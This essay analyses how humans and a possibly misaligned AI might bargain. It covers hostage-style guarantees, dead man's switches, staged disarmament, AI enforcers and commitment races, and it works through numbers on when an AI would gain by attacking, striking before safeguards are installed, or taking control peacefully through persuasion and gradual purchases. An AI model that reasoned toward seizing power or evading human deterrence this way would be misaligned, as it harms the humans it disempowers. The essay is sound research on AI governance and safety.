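Rulers used to guarantee treaties by exchanging hostages, often their own children. An AI could guarantee a settlement by placing equipment where humans could destroy it. A copy of itself would not work as a hostage if it had backups, because losing one copy would hardly matter. Suppose the AI would gain 10 points by breaking the settlement, but human missiles would then have a 60% chance of destroying chip plants worth 20 points to it. It would lose 12 points on average, more than it would gain, so it should keep the settlement.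 The guarantee would last only until the AI had built enough plants elsewhere.

Salib and Goldstein suggest a *dead man's switch*, which would destroy things the AI wanted if the AI took over. They compare it to a Russian system that could launch nuclear weapons even after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Such a switch would make a scorched-earth threat more believable, because no survivor would have to decide to carry it out.

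If an AI has a 95% chance of winning and would lose 10 points by fighting, humans can hold at most 15 points. A switch with a 50% chance of destroying another 30 points after an AI victory would add about 14 points to the AI's expected losses and raise the humans' maximum to about 29. But if the switch also had a 1% chance of going off by accident each year, the chance of an accident within fifty years would be roughly 40%. The AI would also have a reason to attack before humans finished installing the switch.

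*Verified disarmament* would reduce the danger, but the side that disarms first becomes vulnerable. Small steps reduce this problem. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of winning, holds 60 of 100 points and would lose 5 by fighting. If humans give up some weapons and its chance rises to 64%, war is worth 59 points, so it still prefers peace. If they give up enough at once to raise its chance to 70%, war is worth 65 points, so it prefers to attack. The AI would have to give up some of its own weapons before humans took the next step. Inspectors could count missiles and large data centers, but they could not be sure of finding every hidden copy of the AI.

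Governments could also stop the balance from changing. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. If the halt worked, humans would have less reason to attack early out of fear of a stronger AI. The halt would come too late if an AI were already dominant, and an AI that had been waiting to grow stronger might act before it took effect.

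### Could AIs enforce the deal?

All these arrangements are substitutes for an authority that could punish whichever side broke an agreement. *Freeing Thucydides* proposes that AI could become that authority. Citizens can rely on contracts because a state enforces them, and the American states created a federal government with power over themselves. Rival countries have never trusted a global institution with that much power. They might trust an AI that controlled weapons if they had strong guarantees that it would always follow agreed rules.

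The parties' own AIs could negotiate the rules, jointly train the enforcer and keep its weights in shared custody. The essay acknowledges that one party might secretly sabotage the enforcer and that any method of checking it would also need checking. But the parties would need only enough confidence to prefer the deal to war, and small agreements could build trust for larger ones. A commenter objected that as the stakes rise, countries that could not bear the risk of losing might instead fight before they reached a deal.

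The proposal seems more promising for rival governments with AIs they trust than for humans facing a misaligned AI. Those humans would need a trustworthy AI to help build or inspect the enforcer, since they might not notice a hidden bias in it themselves.

Reliable commitments can also cause conflict. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two AIs that can bind themselves before they negotiate. Each chooses a *program*, a rule for deciding what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. For example, one AI's program might demand everything if it can prove that the other AI would give in. Otherwise, it would accept no less than half and fight if they disagree.

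Bargaining begins once each AI knows which program the other has chosen. If one is committed to getting at least 50% and the other to getting at least 70%, their demands add up to 120%. Neither can back down, so both do whatever their programs specify for a failed negotiation, which might be to walk away or to fight.

An AI has an incentive to commit to a demand early, because the other side may then have to accept what is left. The other side can protect itself by closing its information channels. A demand it has not seen cannot influence it, so the AI gains less by making the demand. But if both sides close their channels, each may commit without knowing what the other has demanded.

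In this model, all commitments are credible and neither side has private information. Conflict can therefore occur even without bluffing or broken promises, the main causes of war in the standard model. DiGiovanni also does not assume that the AIs predict each other's commitments correctly.

The same thing could happen between humans and an AI. Suppose they are dividing 100 points, and any division that gives the AI between 85 and 98 is better for both than war. The AI binds itself to demand at least 95, while a treaty commits human governments to keep at least 10. These commitments add up to 105 points, so the two sides fight even though many divisions would be better for both. If only the AI can bind itself, humans avoid war by settling for the remaining 5 points.

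A safer commitment would include a rule for renegotiating when demands clash. For example, both sides could agree to divide the prize at the midpoint of the range. They would have to agree before making rigid demands, and each would have to prevent the other from exploiting the rule by asking for too much.

### Taking control without a war

An AI could avoid most of these costs by gaining control without fighting. It could persuade people to obey it, buy up property legally, or gradually replace humans in the economy and government.

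Barnett and a critic debated whether such cases count as takeovers in the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. Barnett argued that compromise serves an AI better than conquest, but he applied this argument only to violent or unlawful takeovers, because he thinks that is what most people mean by "takeover".

The critic replied that people should fear other kinds of takeover too. AIs might invent an ideology so compelling that its followers would accept starvation to support a growing robot economy. Or they might bribe politicians to legalize heat pollution from undersea factories, which would then multiply until the oceans boiled. The critic added that a takeover could be lawful and peaceful without being voluntary.

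Barnett considered the second example violent and unlawful, unless bribery were legal and nobody tried to stop the factories. He also thought honest persuasion was very hard to distinguish from propaganda in speculative scenarios. But he conceded that his argument did not address people voluntarily handing control to AIs through a lawful, peaceful process. The critic responded that legal lobbying could replace the bribes, and that people do not call coal companies violent when their pollution contributes to floods.

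The costs of war deter an AI only if somebody would fight. If people tried to destroy the factories, the AI would risk damage and defeat. It could avoid both by persuading people that the factories were harmless, although the result for humans could be the same.

Humans can also lose a great deal through a bargain that both sides prefer to war. In the model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, if AI makes resources twenty times as productive in human hands, humans need only 5% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI no longer depends on humans and does not care about them, they can get that much only if conflict would make the AI lose more than 5% of what it could produce with all resources.

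If the AI would lose only 2% in a conflict, humans can hold at most 2% of resources. In the model, this leaves them with about half the well-being they had before AI, even without a fight. This is more likely with a more capable AI, because the same physical damage is a smaller fraction of what it can produce.

The paper also cites the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and coauthors, who argue that governments, economies and cultures have served people partly because they needed human work and thought. Once machines provide both, a government that no longer relies on taxpayers or soldiers has less reason to respond to the public. People could lose influence this way without any AI planning a takeover.

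Gradual losses are hard to resist because each one may be too small to fight over. Suppose humans would lose 3 points by resisting, while the AI's lawful purchases reduce their share by 2 points a year. In any single year they lose less by giving way, but after thirty years they have lost 60 points. Their chance of winning a war has probably fallen too, since the AI now owns more of the factories and power stations.

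Humans who looked ahead would give up the 3 points at the start, but they would first have to agree that the trend was dangerous while the individual sales still seemed profitable. They would also need a threshold for acting, and it would be hard to set because an AI that owns 30% of the world's land is not obviously more threatening than one that owns 29%.

Another commenter on *Freeing Thucydides* is more optimistic and expects agreements to restrain the competitive pressures that would otherwise push humans aside. *Freeing Thucydides* itself warns that such an agreement would serve whoever held power when the parties made it. If humans had already lost most of their property and influence, the agreement could make those losses permanent.
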